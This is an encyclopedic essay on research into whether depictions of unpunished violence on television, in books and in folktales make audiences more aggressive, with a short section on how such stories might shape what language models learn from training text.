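# Unpunished wrongdoing in stories and the disputed evidence that audiences imitate it

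## What the dispute is about

Researchers on media violence study whether violent stories make the people who watch, read or play them more aggressive. Psychologists took up the question in earnest in the early 1960s, after television had spread through American homes, and they have not settled it. Part of the dispute is about the many stories in which wrongdoers go unpunished. Some psychologists hold that audiences learn from these stories that people can benefit from doing wrong. More recently, people have raised the same worry about language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, because they are trained on huge amounts of human writing, much of it fiction.

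In a television drama, a man wants another man's car keys. The owner refuses, so the man punches him, takes the keys and drives away, and the scene ends there. A viewer might learn just how to throw a punch, or might learn that force works on people who refuse you, or that nobody comes after you when you use it. The viewer might instead learn only that this character is a brute who will get what he deserves by the end of the episode. A program that predicts text would process the same scene as a script, one word after another. Most directly, it could learn what tends to come next, which after the punch and the theft is more likely to be an engine starting than a police siren.

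Punching the owner and taking his car are both transgressions, acts that break a moral or legal norm. Lying and fraud are transgressions too, but most of the research deals with physical violence. Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003), in *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, define aggression as any behaviour intended to harm another person, which includes insults and malicious rumours as well as blows. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* adds a useful condition, that the aggressor believes the victim wants to avoid the harm, which excludes a dentist treating a patient. Violence is severe physical aggression that carries a real risk of serious injury. Anderson and his co-authors concede that no agreed line separates aggression from violence and say that none is needed to understand the findings. But the distinction matters, because a student who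 gives a stranger a louder blast of noise in a laboratory has shown aggression but done something far less serious than assault. The American Psychological Association's 2015 resolution on video games linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime, and, according to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, many scholars thought even the link to aggression was overstated.

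In the psychology of learning, vicarious reinforcement is a change in an observer's behaviour that comes from seeing someone else rewarded or punished. For example, a viewer who has never gained anything by force might grow readier to use it after watching the man drive off. The man escapes punishment and also gets a car. A character who hits someone, gains nothing and walks away also escapes punishment, but there is no reason to assume that viewers learn the same thing from both scenes.

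### The learning hypothesis

The best-developed account of how a viewer might learn from such a scene comes from the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, Bandura (2001) argues that the viewer must first notice the act, and that people are more likely to notice an attractive character, a striking deed or a method that looks useful. The viewer must then remember it. The memory is closer to a rule than a recording, something like "people hand over what you want if you hit them", stored together with how the act turned out.

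The viewer uses the outcome to form an expectation about similar acts. According to Bandura, this expectation depends on the viewer's judgements about whether he could do what the character did, whether it brought the character good or bad results, and whether he would get the same results if he tried it. The last judgement matters most here, because a viewer can agree that the character got away with everything and still believe that he himself would not.

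Finally, a viewer may or may not act on the expectation. Bandura separates learning from performance, since people "do not perform everything they learn". Someone might remember the lesson of the car keys for years and never have occasion to use it. This also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a viewer who behaves well all afternoon may still have learned something. A viewer who sees the thief arrested still learns how to take a car, but also learns a reason not to.

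Bandura describes two restraints on wrongdoing: self-reproach and the expectation that other people will punish or condemn it. A story that leaves wrongdoing unpunished can weaken that expectation. But Bandura also objects that television shows physical aggression as a preferred way to settle conflicts, that the aggression mostly works, and that superheroes use it to defeat evil. A superhero goes unpunished because the audience is meant to think he is right, and such a story could weaken self-reproach without teaching anyone that criminals go free.

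The Michigan psychologist L. Rowell Huesmann proposed further mechanisms to explain effects that last into adulthood. *The Impact of Electronic Media Violence* (Huesmann, 2007) describes how children store "scripts", or rough plans for handling situations such as a quarrel. They also form beliefs about how hostile other people are, and later about which behaviour is acceptable. In this account, children learn these scripts and beliefs from family, friends and neighbours as well as from the screen.

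### Three claims that people run together

The dispute involves three claims: that stories show a great deal of unpunished violence, that audiences come to expect violence to go unpunished, and that audiences become more aggressive. Each needs its own evidence because each can be true while the next is false, though they are easily mistaken for a single finding.

Researchers can count how often wrongdoing goes unpunished in stories. In one large count of television programmes, coders found no punishment in 71% of violent scenes, but that figure doesn't measure what viewers believe about real life. Someone who has watched many brawls on television may still know that he would lose his job for starting one at work. Bandura's own theory allows for this, since he argues that the media shape people's picture of the world most where they have little direct experience to correct it. Nearly everyone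 learns in early childhood what happens when you hit someone, but far fewer people have seen a burglary investigation from the inside. By that reasoning, if people learn from stories at all that wrongdoing goes unpunished, they should learn it more readily about burglary than about hitting someone.

Expecting to go unpunished doesn't by itself make people do wrong. Many people believe that the police rarely catch bicycle thieves but still don't steal bicycles, because they don't want to or would think badly of themselves if they did.

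Conversely, violent stories might make people more aggressive without teaching them anything about punishment, which is a bigger problem for the evidence. Anderson and colleagues list several ways this could happen. In priming, a violent scene brings related ideas to mind, so that for a while the viewer is quicker to read an ambiguous shove as an attack. In arousal, an exciting film raises the heart rate, and a viewer who is still keyed up may blame the feeling on whoever annoys him next. This effect may last only minutes, and any exciting activity can produce it. People also imitate what they see more or less automatically. None of these effects depends on how the scene ends, so a film in which the murderer is hanged could still make a viewer more aggressive.

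An experiment that compares a violent film with a film about dolphins cannot show whether impunity matters. To test that, researchers have to keep the violence the same and change what happens to the aggressor. Bandura did this in some of his Bobo doll experiments of the 1960s, in which children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll. Anderson and his co-authors think rewards make observed behaviour more likely to stick, but they do not think a reward is necessary for violent media to have an effect. They would therefore still consider violent television a problem if every villain were punished.

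### The two camps

Bandura, Huesmann, Craig Anderson and Anderson's frequent co-author Brad Bushman hold that exposure to violent media teaches aggression. By 2003 Anderson and seven colleagues, including Huesmann, were calling the scientific debate "essentially over". They compare a boy who has played violent games for years and never killed anybody to a smoker who hasn't got lung cancer, arguing that in both cases the habit raised the odds without guaranteeing the outcome. Huesmann also says that violent acts seldom have a single cause.

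The best-known critic is Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who has spent much of his career re-examining these studies. He and other critics make two arguments, and a reader can accept either without the other.

One dispute is about whether aggressive people choose violent entertainment, in which case the two may go together even if the entertainment has no effect. Ferguson, Rueda and colleagues (2008), in *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, call their version of this idea the catalyst model. In this model, genes and family violence make a person prone to violence, and strain such as a divorce or legal trouble sets him off. What he has seen on screen may supply the style of the attack, but without it he would still attack someone in some other way. *Seven‐year‐olds’ aggressive choices in a computer game can be predicted in infancy* provides some support for selection. It used a specially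 built game in which children could respond to social challenges aggressively or otherwise. Angry aggressiveness in infancy, before the children could have learned it from computer games, predicted both their aggressive choices at seven and how often they played computer games.

A related problem is that a third variable, most obviously sex, may drive both the viewing and the aggression. Boys play more violent games than girls and are also more aggressive. *Violent Video Games, Catharsis Seeking, Bullying, and Delinquency* (Ferguson, Olson and colleagues, 2010) points out that a raw correlation between games and aggression may therefore reflect little more than this sex difference.

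Random assignment avoids these problems because players don't choose their game. In the 2008 study, Ferguson and colleagues had 101 students play a violent or a non-violent game, some by assignment and some by choice, and found that the assigned game made no difference to how aggressive they were afterwards. This result fits the catalyst model, but it is weak evidence because an experiment with so few people would often miss an effect of the size that Anderson's side reports.

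Selection and exposure can operate together. *From exposure to identification*, a study of violent Malayalam cinema and its young audience, mentions recent research on a "downward spiral", in which the influence runs both ways.

Critics also argue that many of the measured effects are artefacts of how researchers ran and reported their studies. They often cite the noise test, in which a participant believes he is competing against someone on reaction time and sets the loudness and length of the noise that the loser will hear. Researchers can score this by loudness, by length, after wins, after losses, or by some mixture, and different teams have scored it differently. Ferguson and colleagues (2008) note that in an experiment Anderson published with Karen Dill in 2000, only one of the four noise measures showed a significant effect, and that effect would have disappeared under a standard correction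 for testing several things at once.

Ferguson has also attacked the theory behind the findings. In Psychiatric Times' *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal*, he calls the older view a "hypodermic needle" model, in which passive viewers automatically imitate what they see. That description partly fits the short-term imitation that Anderson's group describes, but it fits Bandura's theory poorly. In Bandura's theory, viewers choose what to attend to, judge whether the behaviour would work for them, and usually do not imitate it.

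### How the two sides measure

Much of the dispute is about effect sizes, usually given here as a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly two measures go together. Zero means no linear relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance the two measures share, so an *r* of .20 means 4% and an *r* of .10 means 1%. A correlation does not show why two things go together. Ferguson and colleagues (the 2010 team) found an *r* of −.95 between American video game sales and serious youth violence from 1996 to 2005. This is an almost perfect relation, but violence fell as sales rose, the opposite of what people fear. The team warned that games were very unlikely to be the reason violence fell.

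A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. The published averages in this field run from about .06 for long-term studies of games to .38 for older experiments on film and television. Pooling removes much of the chance error but does not correct a flaw that the studies share.

Publication bias is one such fault. If journals print studies that find an effect and researchers leave the others unpublished, the average of the published studies will be too high. Huesmann replies that, by one calculation, it would take more than 500,000 unpublished null results to overturn the link between violent media and aggression. That calculation tests whether the average would still differ from zero, so Ferguson's side can accept it and still argue that the true effect is a good deal smaller than the published one.

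Researchers disagree about how small an effect can be and still matter. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, committed in advance to treating anything under .10, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect, as no support for a meaningful relationship. They report that one reviewer wanted the line at about .04 and another at about .2. Anderson and colleagues reply that tiny effects add up. Differences in skill between baseball batters explain about 0.3% of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit on a given turn, yet they decide championships. Aspirin explained about 0.1% of the variance in heart attacks, and doctors stopped the trial early because withholding the drug seemed wrong. Everyone believes those small effects are real, but Drummond and his co-authors doubt that the effect of media violence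 is. They argue that with measures this loose, faulty methods alone could produce a correlation of about .05.

### The same scene as training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including crime novels and court reports. In later stages, called post-training, developers use example answers, ratings and other feedback to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

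The three claims about audiences have rough counterparts for language models. The training text may contain many unpunished wrongs, the model may come to give high probability to endings in which the wrongdoer gets away, and the assistant may behave worse as a result. Inferring one of these claims from another is at least as uncertain as it is for people. A model that has learned that the thief in a thriller may drive off has also had to learn that a court report is likely to end with the thief being sentenced, and neither skill determines what the assistant will do when a user asks for help with stealing a car. Bandura's steps also apply only in part. Training adjusts the model on every token, including those a human viewer would ignore, and nothing in pretraining corresponds to a viewer's desire for the car.

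## How often screen violence is punished

The 71% figure comes from the National Television Violence Study, the largest count of violence on American television. Researchers at four universities ran it from 1994 to 1997 as a content analysis, in which trained coders watched a sample of programmes and recorded a defined set of features.

In 1993 Senator Paul Simon and other politicians were pressing the entertainment industry to look more closely at how it depicted violence. The cable industry's trade body, the National Cable Television Association, responded by commissioning an independent study for $3.3 million. Wilson's *National Television Violence Study*, an encyclopedia article by one of the researchers, describes an advisory council of seventeen organisations whose job was to protect the team's independence, although a third of its members came from the entertainment industry. The University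 of California, Santa Barbara, handled drama, comedy, films, children's shows and music videos, and produced the figures on punishment.

### What the coders counted

From October to June of each season, the Santa Barbara team recorded about 2,700 hours of television on 23 channels, including the four big networks, three independent stations in Los Angeles, public television, and basic and premium cable. It chose programmes individually at random from those nine months, between six in the morning and eleven at night, to build a composite week for each channel, so that a war or a school shooting couldn't dominate the sample. Over three years the sample came to more than 8,000 hours and 9,500 programmes, while earlier studies had usually covered 80 to 120 hours. The study excluded news, sport, game shows, religious programmes and infomercials.

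Violence meant a credible threat of physical force, the use of force intended to harm a living being, or visible injuries from an off-screen attack. Insults didn't count, nor did accidents, such as a hunter tripping and shooting his friend. Violence by or against cartoon animals counted.

The coders judged each programme at three levels. The smallest was the incident, in which one aggressor does one kind of violence to one victim. If a man punches a car's owner and then pulls a gun on the owner's wife, those are two incidents. The next level was the scene, a run of connected incidents without a real break, such as a whole bar fight. The largest was the entire programme. For each incident, coders recorded whether the aggressor was good or bad, and for each scene, whether anyone rewarded or punished the violence. They waited until the end of the programme to judge its overall pattern of punishment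 and whether it carried a message against violence.

The coders counted more things as punishment than an ordinary reader would expect. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a Michigan State University master's thesis that reanalysed the third year of data, sets out the rules. A scene contained punishment if the aggressor expressed regret, if another character condemned what he had done, if someone took non-violent action such as arresting him, or if a third party used force to stop him. A friend saying "you shouldn't have done that" was therefore a punishment. Coders also watched the next scene, so an arrest there still counted. The victim's own revenge did not count. If a car thief knocked down the owner, and the owner got up and broke the thief's nose, the coder recorded a new violent incident and no punishment, though most viewers would think the thief had been punished.

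More than fifty undergraduates did the coding each year, after about forty hours of classes and twenty hours of practice. They worked alone, and every week half of them coded the same programme so that the researchers could compare their answers. Wilson reports agreement of at least 80% on nearly every measure. For the third year, however, Hwang reports that in a typical test only 68% of coders came within a fifth of the most common count of violent incidents, and 78% did so for scenes. When they coded the same stretch of film, their agreement was .93 on whether another character had condemned the violence but .74 on whether the aggressor was a good or a bad person. The punishment figures are therefore more reliable than the figures about heroes and villains.

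These are the main results over the three years, sorted by the unit on which the coders made each judgement:

| Unit | What the coders found |
|---|---|
| Incident | "Good" characters started nearly 40%. About half showed the victim suffering no harm or pain. More than half involved force that would kill or incapacitate a real person. |
| Scene | 71% contained no remorse, criticism or penalty at the time of the violence. About 40% had a humorous context. |
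| Programme | 60% of all programmes contained violence. Of the violent ones, more than a third had bad characters who were never punished, 15% showed lasting damage to the victim's family, friends or community, and under 5% carried an antiviolence theme. |

The "good" aggressors in the first row include characters the coders marked as both good and bad. Hwang attributed 4,731 of the third year's roughly 16,000 incidents, or about three in ten, to purely good characters and 7,200 to purely bad ones.

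### Why most scenes go unpunished when most villains may not

The unpunished share can be nearly three-quarters when counted by scene and little more than a third when counted by programme, because a programme can leave most of its violent scenes unpunished and still punish the villain at the end. If a crime drama has six violent scenes and the police arrest the killer in the last one, five of the six scenes (83%) contain no punishment, even though the killer is caught. An essay in a special issue of *RTV Theory and Practice* (1979) made the same observation fifteen years before the American study began. It argued that screen aggression often meets with punishment only once, at the end, and serves the aggressor's purposes until then. Viewers therefore learn, according to the essay, that "the reward of a violent transgression is quite good", apart from the occasional unpleasant exception.

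The programme figure also does not mean that villains are punished in the other two-thirds of violent programmes, because some of those programmes have no bad characters. In a slapstick comedy or a war film, the coder may find plenty of violence but nobody who qualifies as a villain.

Which figure matters more depends on how a viewer understands the story. Wilson argues that children under seven attend mostly to what immediately follows an act and can't yet connect an arrest at the end with a punch near the beginning. For them, the scene figure would be the better guide. An adult who has seen many detective stories knows within minutes that the killer will be caught, so an unpunished murder in the first act is hardly evidence to that viewer that murderers escape punishment. The counts can't confirm this argument, because they don't measure how viewers understand stories.

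Writers have a good reason to leave punishment until late. In the 1970s the psychologist Dolf Zillmann and several colleagues developed disposition theory to explain why people enjoy drama. According to the theory, viewers judge characters morally, much as they judge real people, and like or dislike them accordingly. They then enjoy the story most when the characters they like do well and the ones they dislike do badly. There is experimental support for the link between moral judgment and liking. In a 1977 study that Hwang describes, Zillmann and Joanne Cantor showed children a short film whose main character was kind, unkind or neutral, and the children liked the kind character significantly more than the unkind one.

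If the theory is right, audiences want to see the villain punished, but that desire takes time to build. A villain who is imprisoned early can't threaten anyone for the rest of the story. Each scene in which he gets away with something makes his downfall more satisfying, but researchers also count it as an unpunished scene. A high figure for unpunished scenes is therefore to be expected even from storytellers who always punish the guilty in the end.

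The violent programmes in which bad characters are never punished are harder for the theory to explain. They make up more than a third of violent programmes, which is a large share if audiences dislike seeing villains escape. Some of these characters may be minor thugs whose fate is never shown, and some may be cartoon villains who have to return in later episodes. Neither explanation has been tested against the study's data, so the programme figure remains the study's best evidence that television leaves wrongdoers unpunished.

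Disposition theory also implies that viewers won't mind when a hero's violence goes unpunished. Hwang cites a 1987 count of prime-time television by James Potter and William Ware in which 92% of heroes' violent acts brought a reward and the story presented 97% as justified. In Hwang's analysis of the later study's data, 41.4% of the incidents with good aggressors took place in scenes that contained punishment, against 38.9% of those with bad aggressors. Hwang had decided beforehand to ignore differences of less than five percentage points, so the two groups count as the same on this measure, although the 1987 figures would lead one to expect much less punishment for good characters.

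Hwang's punishment figures for heroes and villains are bound to be close, because heroes and villains mostly fight each other and Hwang applied each scene's coding to every incident in it. When a detective knocks down a kidnapper and handcuffs him, both the kidnapper's violence and the detective's count as occurring in a punished scene. The figures therefore don't show that television punishes heroes as often as villains. Coding by scene may also explain why around 40% of incidents fall in punished scenes when only 29% of scenes contain punishment, since long fights contain more incidents and give somebody more time to object. The thesis doesn't follow the good characters to the end of the programme, where a difference between them and the villains would be most likely to appear.

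### How 73% became an argument for the V-chip

The first year's results came out on 6 February 1996 and showed that perpetrators went unpunished in 73% of violent scenes. On National Public Radio that day, *Tv Violence* (Gladstone, 1996) reported that the researchers had found television "awash in mayhem that mostly goes unpunished". Politicians in Washington were then arguing about the V-chip, a device in the television set that lets parents block programmes by rating. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts and the device's chief promoter, called the study "devastating" for the television industry. He cited the 73% figure and the finding that only 4% of violent programmes emphasised an antiviolence theme. He thought the industry had started the study to stop the V-chip and had ended up with one of the best arguments for the device.

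Markey correctly described the figure as a share of scenes but omitted that it covers only punishment at the time of the violence. Without that qualification, people could easily conclude that criminals got away in nearly three-quarters of television stories. Other accounts omit the qualification and also get the unit wrong. *Television Violence* (Aidman, 1997), a digest for parents and teachers, reports from the second year that 75% of "violent actions" went unpenalised. It then gives a much lower figure, 37%, for programmes whose villains escaped, without explaining how both could be right.

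Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which required the V-chip in new television sets, on 1 February 1996, five days before the study's results were published, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February. Unless the findings had circulated in Congress beforehand, they can't have won many votes, which makes it hard to accept Markey's argument, reported by Wilson, that the study was instrumental in getting the law through. The results did come out in time for the next dispute, over the ratings that the chip would read. At a White House meeting later that month, as the Center for the Digital Future (2014) recounts, the industry committed to delivering a rating system by the end of the year, and children's advocates and broadcasters then argued about how detailed it should be.

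Broadcasters disputed the study from the start and could cite a rival one. A UCLA team watched nearly 3,000 hours of network television in the 1994–95 season, which was also the first year of the cable-funded study, and judged whether each programme handled its violence responsibly in context. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (1995) reported that the team found the four networks generally responsible but criticised their films, children's shows and on-air promotions. A later UCLA report, funded by the networks, found that the number of prime-time series raising concern had halved in three years. Over much the same period, the Santa Barbara team found violence in a growing share of prime-time network programmes.

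The Los Angeles Times' *TV Violence Up in Prime Time, Study Finds* quotes Martin Franks of CBS complaining that the researchers treated *Schindler's List* and *Die Hard* as the same thing. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, because both films count equally towards the 60% of programmes that contain violence. It is less fair to the rest of the study, whose coders recorded motive, pain, punishment and theme to tell such films apart. Although cable companies funded the study, it found the most violence on their own premium channels, where 92% of prime-time programmes contained some.

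### Earlier, foreign and later counts

The longest series of counts began earlier, in 1967, when George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania started analysing television drama for a presidential commission on violence. He continued for more than two decades in a project called Cultural Indicators. In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) covered 1,674 programmes from 1967 to 1979 and found very little change. Their Violence Index, which combines how many programmes contain violence, how often it occurs and how many characters take part, was 174 in 1979, compared with an average of 178 for the whole period. Children's weekend programmes scored 210.

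Gerbner was more interested in power than in punishment. He thought that television violence showed viewers "who is strong and who is weak", so his team compared how often each type of character hurt others with how often that type got hurt. Good men killed 3.5 times as often as they were killed. These ratios don't measure justice, because a murderer shot by a hero counts as a victim, and so does a bystander shot by the murderer.

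Gerbner later argued that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as meaner and more dangerous than it is. *Television Violence in New Zealand* (King, Bridgman and colleagues, 2003), a review and count for the New Zealand government, gives the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs as about .09, which is under 1% of shared variance. Even if that small effect is real, it is an effect on beliefs about danger, and a person who thinks muggings are common can still believe that the police catch most muggers.

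Cultural Indicators coders did later record what happened to violent characters. *Portraying Power Dynamics* (2013) used the project's scheme on 106 prime-time programmes from the autumn of 2012. For every main character who used violence, the coders decided whether the programme as a whole mostly rewarded it, mostly punished it, did both or did neither. Of 110 such characters, 76 were neither rewarded nor punished, 17 were punished, 11 were rewarded and 6 were both. (The article's text describes the punished characters as rewarded, but its table is clear.) So 79% went unpunished over the whole programme.

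This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that punishment simply comes late, because these are main characters, and in prime time a main character with a gun is often a police officer. The same coders found that only 41 of the violent main characters did anything the story presented as immoral. No more than 23 violent characters received any punishment, so at least 18 of those 41, or 44%, went unpunished. The true number may be higher, because some of the punished characters may have done nothing immoral. This figure counts characters, while the National Television Violence Study counted programmes, so the two can't be compared exactly, but it suggests that a substantial minority of television's wrongdoers were still going unpunished fifteen years later.

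British surveys for the Broadcasting Standards Commission in the late 1990s, which King and colleagues summarise, produced very different results. Only 1% of programmes on free channels had a perpetrator who escaped deserved punishment, compared with 6% on pay channels. Antiviolence messages were also more common, appearing in 11% of violent programmes on free channels and in 30% of the fictional ones.

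British television may really have been more moral, but the coders in the two countries also answered different questions. The American coders recorded whether a bad character was punished, while the British coders first had to decide whether he deserved punishment, which excluded anyone whose violence seemed excusable. The British sample covered 5:30 p.m. to midnight, so it missed most children's cartoons, and it included news and sport, which may have no perpetrator in the dramatic sense. The 1% also appears to be a share of all programmes, and fewer than half of those on the free channels contained violence. Counting only the violent programmes would roughly double the figure, but it would still be far below the American one. It would be rash to cite either figure as how often television punishes wrongdoing without saying what question the coders answered.

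A Japanese study of one week's television in 1977 found that in Japanese-made programmes other than cartoons, good major characters were wounded or killed three times as often as bad ones. In imported programmes, mostly American, the good characters almost never came to harm. The researchers thought that Japanese writers made their heroes suffer to win the audience's sympathy. Audiences can evidently enjoy a drama in which good characters get hurt, at least for a while, and a theory of enjoyment based only on who wins would not explain this.

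Recent counts provide much more information about the amount of violence than about whether it is punished. Çelik (2022), in *A Contextual Comparison of Violence Depicted in Television and Netflix Series*, applied Gerbner's method to the seven Turkish television series with the highest prime-time ratings and to seven Turkish series made by Netflix. The television series contained twice as much violence, so streaming services are not necessarily more violent, even though they operate under looser rules in many countries. This difference doesn't show which group of series leaves more attackers unpunished. Ayna (2025), in *Representation of the Violence on ATV and Netflix*, compared Netflix with a single Turkish channel and combined the count with an analysis of how audiences see the social world.

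For the largest recent count, published as a research letter in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Babak Fotouhi, Brad Bushman and two colleagues searched film subtitles instead of using human coders. They looked for the verbs "kill" and "murder" in 166,534 English-language films released between 1970 and 2020, leaving out passives, denials and questions, such as "she was killed" and "did he murder her?" The share of killing verbs in film dialogue rose over the fifty years, in both crime films and other films.

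A computer can do this for more films than any team of students could watch, but it measures talk of killing rather than killings shown on screen. It counts a gangster's threat and a detective's accusation just before the arrest, because both contain the verb, but it misses a silent strangling. The rise could mean that films show more murders or that characters discuss them more. In either case, the proportion of murderers who are caught could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

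### What the method builds in

Counts of screen violence depend heavily on how violence is defined. King and colleagues list 25 surveys from eleven countries, with rates ranging from 2 violent episodes an hour in Britain in 1987 to 38 an hour in the United States in 1980. The American survey counted verbal abuse and psychological harm, while the British one didn't include verbal abuse, so American television was probably not nineteen times as violent.

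The National Television Violence Study used a narrower definition of violence than most, but it still counted many acts that most people wouldn't call wrongdoing. The definition covers a cartoon cat hitting a mouse with a frying pan, because the cat means to hurt the mouse, and a police officer shooting a man who is about to kill a hostage. In Hwang's data, protecting life was the motive for 57% of the violence by good characters. Stories presented 64% of good characters' violence as justified, compared with 5% of bad characters' violence and about 29% for the two groups combined. In prime time, law officers committed 39% of the good characters' violence.

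A count of unpunished wrongdoing should leave out cases like the officer who saves the hostage, because the officer has broken no norm. The published scene figure of 71% mixes such rescues with muggings, so a reader can't tell how many of those scenes showed crimes. The figure for bad characters who are never punished is better in this respect because it excludes heroes.

The researchers included justified violence because they thought it especially dangerous. Before coding anything, they reviewed earlier research and chose which features to count based on how they expected each to affect viewers. They expected attractive aggressors, justification, rewards and humour to increase the learning of aggression, and punishment and visible pain to reduce it. They labelled a scene "high risk" if an attractive character committed justified, unpunished violence that seemed realistic and did the victim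 little harm, and calculated that a preschool child who mostly watched cartoons would see more than 500 such scenes a year.

Earlier research can reasonably guide the choice of what to count, but the count is not evidence for that research. Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998) quotes the final report as concluding that the study "shows conclusively" that when television portrays violence, "its likely effect is to contribute to the learning of aggression". The study does not show this. As Wilson says when explaining the method, a content analysis "is not a study of how people react to the messages". The 500 scenes are dangerous only if the earlier experiments were right about which scenes are dangerous, and if their findings hold for a child watching a cartoon at home.

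The same article quotes a spokesman for the National Association of Broadcasters, who asked why violent crime was falling if the researchers were correct. That argument is no better, since crime can fall for other reasons even if television slightly increases it.

The study's figures also describe what was broadcast, which may differ from what people watched. The researchers chose the most popular channels, but within them a cartoon at six in the morning had the same chance of selection as a hit drama at nine in the evening. The average viewer would have seen more punishment than the study reports if villains were punished more often in the programmes with the largest audiences, and less if they were punished less often there.

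The figures are also old. The last programmes in the sample aired in 1997, when two-thirds of American homes had cable and none had a streaming service. Television's changes since then affect the unit of analysis as well as the content. The study counted each broadcast as a separate "programme", which suited detective series that solved one case a week. In a drama that tells one story over ten episodes, the villain may go unpunished for nine and be shot in the last. A coder who drew one of those nine at random would probably record a bad character who was never punished, which is accurate for that episode but not for the whole story.

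## How often wrongdoing is punished in books, folktales and text games

Counts of punished wrongdoing on television are a poor guide to a language model's training data, which is mostly text. Researchers have studied written stories much less closely than television. In written stories, they have usually recorded something related to punishment, such as whether an attack succeeded or whether readers disliked the attacker, and seldom whether anyone punished the attacker.

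### Books for children and teenagers

For *Violence and the Social Structure as Reflected in Children's Books* (1974), Huggins and Straus took 125 titles from lists of recommended children's books, five for every fifth year from 1850 to 1970, and read fifteen randomly chosen pages of each. They counted 264 uses or threats of physical force meant to hurt someone. Three-quarters of the books had at least one on those pages, and *The Boys' King Arthur* had ten.

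In 72% of cases the attacker wanted something besides the victim's pain. Huggins and Straus could tell how 171 of these attacks turned out, and 60% of those achieved their purpose. The books presented 55% of the purposeful attacks as legitimate, compared with 28% of the attacks meant only to hurt.

Huggins and Straus took this as evidence that the books do not show violence in order to condemn it. If the books did, they reasoned, violent characters would usually suffer for what they did, but most got what they wanted. In books, as on television, though, the punishment may come later. In the harsher versions of *The Three Little Pigs*, the wolf eats two pigs and the third pig boils the wolf. A coder could record three successful attacks there, even though the third is the wolf's punishment for the first two. Huggins and Straus themselves cite this story as an example of their observation that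 characters who die violently have often done something wrong first. A coder who reads only scattered pages can also easily miss a punishment that comes several chapters after the crime.

Coyne, Callister and colleagues (2011), in *A Mean Read*, came closer to counting punishment. They coded the aggression in forty adolescent novels from the *New York Times* bestseller list of June and July 2008 and found that most of it had no consequences in the story. This resembles the television result, but the acts were different. Physical attacks were less common in these novels than verbal aggression or relational aggression, which means harming someone's friendships or reputation, for example by spreading rumours. Students who spread rumours in real schools often face no consequences either, so the novelists may have been describing ordinary life.

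Sarah Coyne also counted swearing in forty teenage bestsellers. According to *Foul-mouthed characters in teen books have it all, study finds* (2012), the characters who swore more tended to be richer, better looking and of higher status. Coyne thought this mattered because adolescents are more likely to imitate characters who are presented favourably. However, neither count measured effects on readers.

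### Victorian novels and folktales

Miss Prism, the governess in Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, says of her own novel, "The good ended happily, and the bad unhappily. That is what Fiction means." *Hierarchy in the Library* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2008) examined good and bad characters in novels of that period, but not whether they ended happily. In an online questionnaire, 519 readers rated the motives and personality of 435 characters from 201 British novels of the long nineteenth century, and reported their feelings about the characters. Readers disliked the antagonists, who wanted power over other people and little else, and liked the protagonists, who tended to cooperate.

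These ratings fit disposition theory's claim that audiences like or dislike characters on moral grounds, but they don't show how often characters failed when readers wanted them to. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that novels let readers share in the resistance to bullies that keeps hunter-gatherer bands equal, and perhaps strengthen the same impulse in real life. If so, these novels would teach, roughly, that wrongdoing meets resistance, but the ratings don't measure how anyone behaved after reading.

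A comparison of 21 Grimm folktales with 19 Japanese ones found that both groups tended to reward good and punish evil. It's harder to say how often wrongdoers in folktales go unpunished.

In *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to analyse 2,697 folktales from 55 countries in English translation. The model identified each tale's main character and answered sixteen questions about the character's conduct, such as whether it involved cruelty, or cheating and lying. It also rated how the tale portrayed the character, on a five-point scale from villain to hero. It placed 54.6% of the characters on the heroic side and 26% in the middle, which leaves about 19% on the villainous side.

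To check the model, five trained students rated fifty of the tales. On the scale from villain to hero, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at .83 with the students' average, higher than the typical correlation between two students (.70). It did less well on the detailed questions, where its answers tended to indicate more moral content than the students' did.

An earlier study by Wu, Wang and Mihalcea, *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales* (2023), used lists of moral words, and its results suggested that folktales teach more by good example than by bad. Mitran and his co-authors object that such lists count words like "father" and "emperor" as signs of respect for authority, when they may only show that folktales have many fathers and emperors. Using their own method, they found no consistent tilt towards virtue across the different kinds of moral conduct.

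A folktale hero can do wrong and profit from it, so the heroes' share does not by itself show that folktales are moral stories. Puss in Boots threatens peasants, lies to a king and eats an ogre to get the ogre's castle, and he ends the story as a great lord. Mitran and colleagues rated portrayal separately from conduct for this reason, but they did not ask whether anyone punished the misconduct.

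Adding that question would now cost little. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, describe language models as a cheap, practical way to analyse stories in bulk, and call for more large studies of this kind. But even a perfect count of these folktales would cover only about five million words. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, and very little of that text is folklore, canonical fiction or the kind of book librarians recommend to children. Wrongdoers may fare quite differently in crime reports and amateur fiction on the web.

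### Text games that keep score

In a text game, the player reads a description of a scene, types or chooses an action, and reads what happens next. Many of these games award points, so a researcher can compare how wrong an action is with the points it earns, without interpreting the end of the story.

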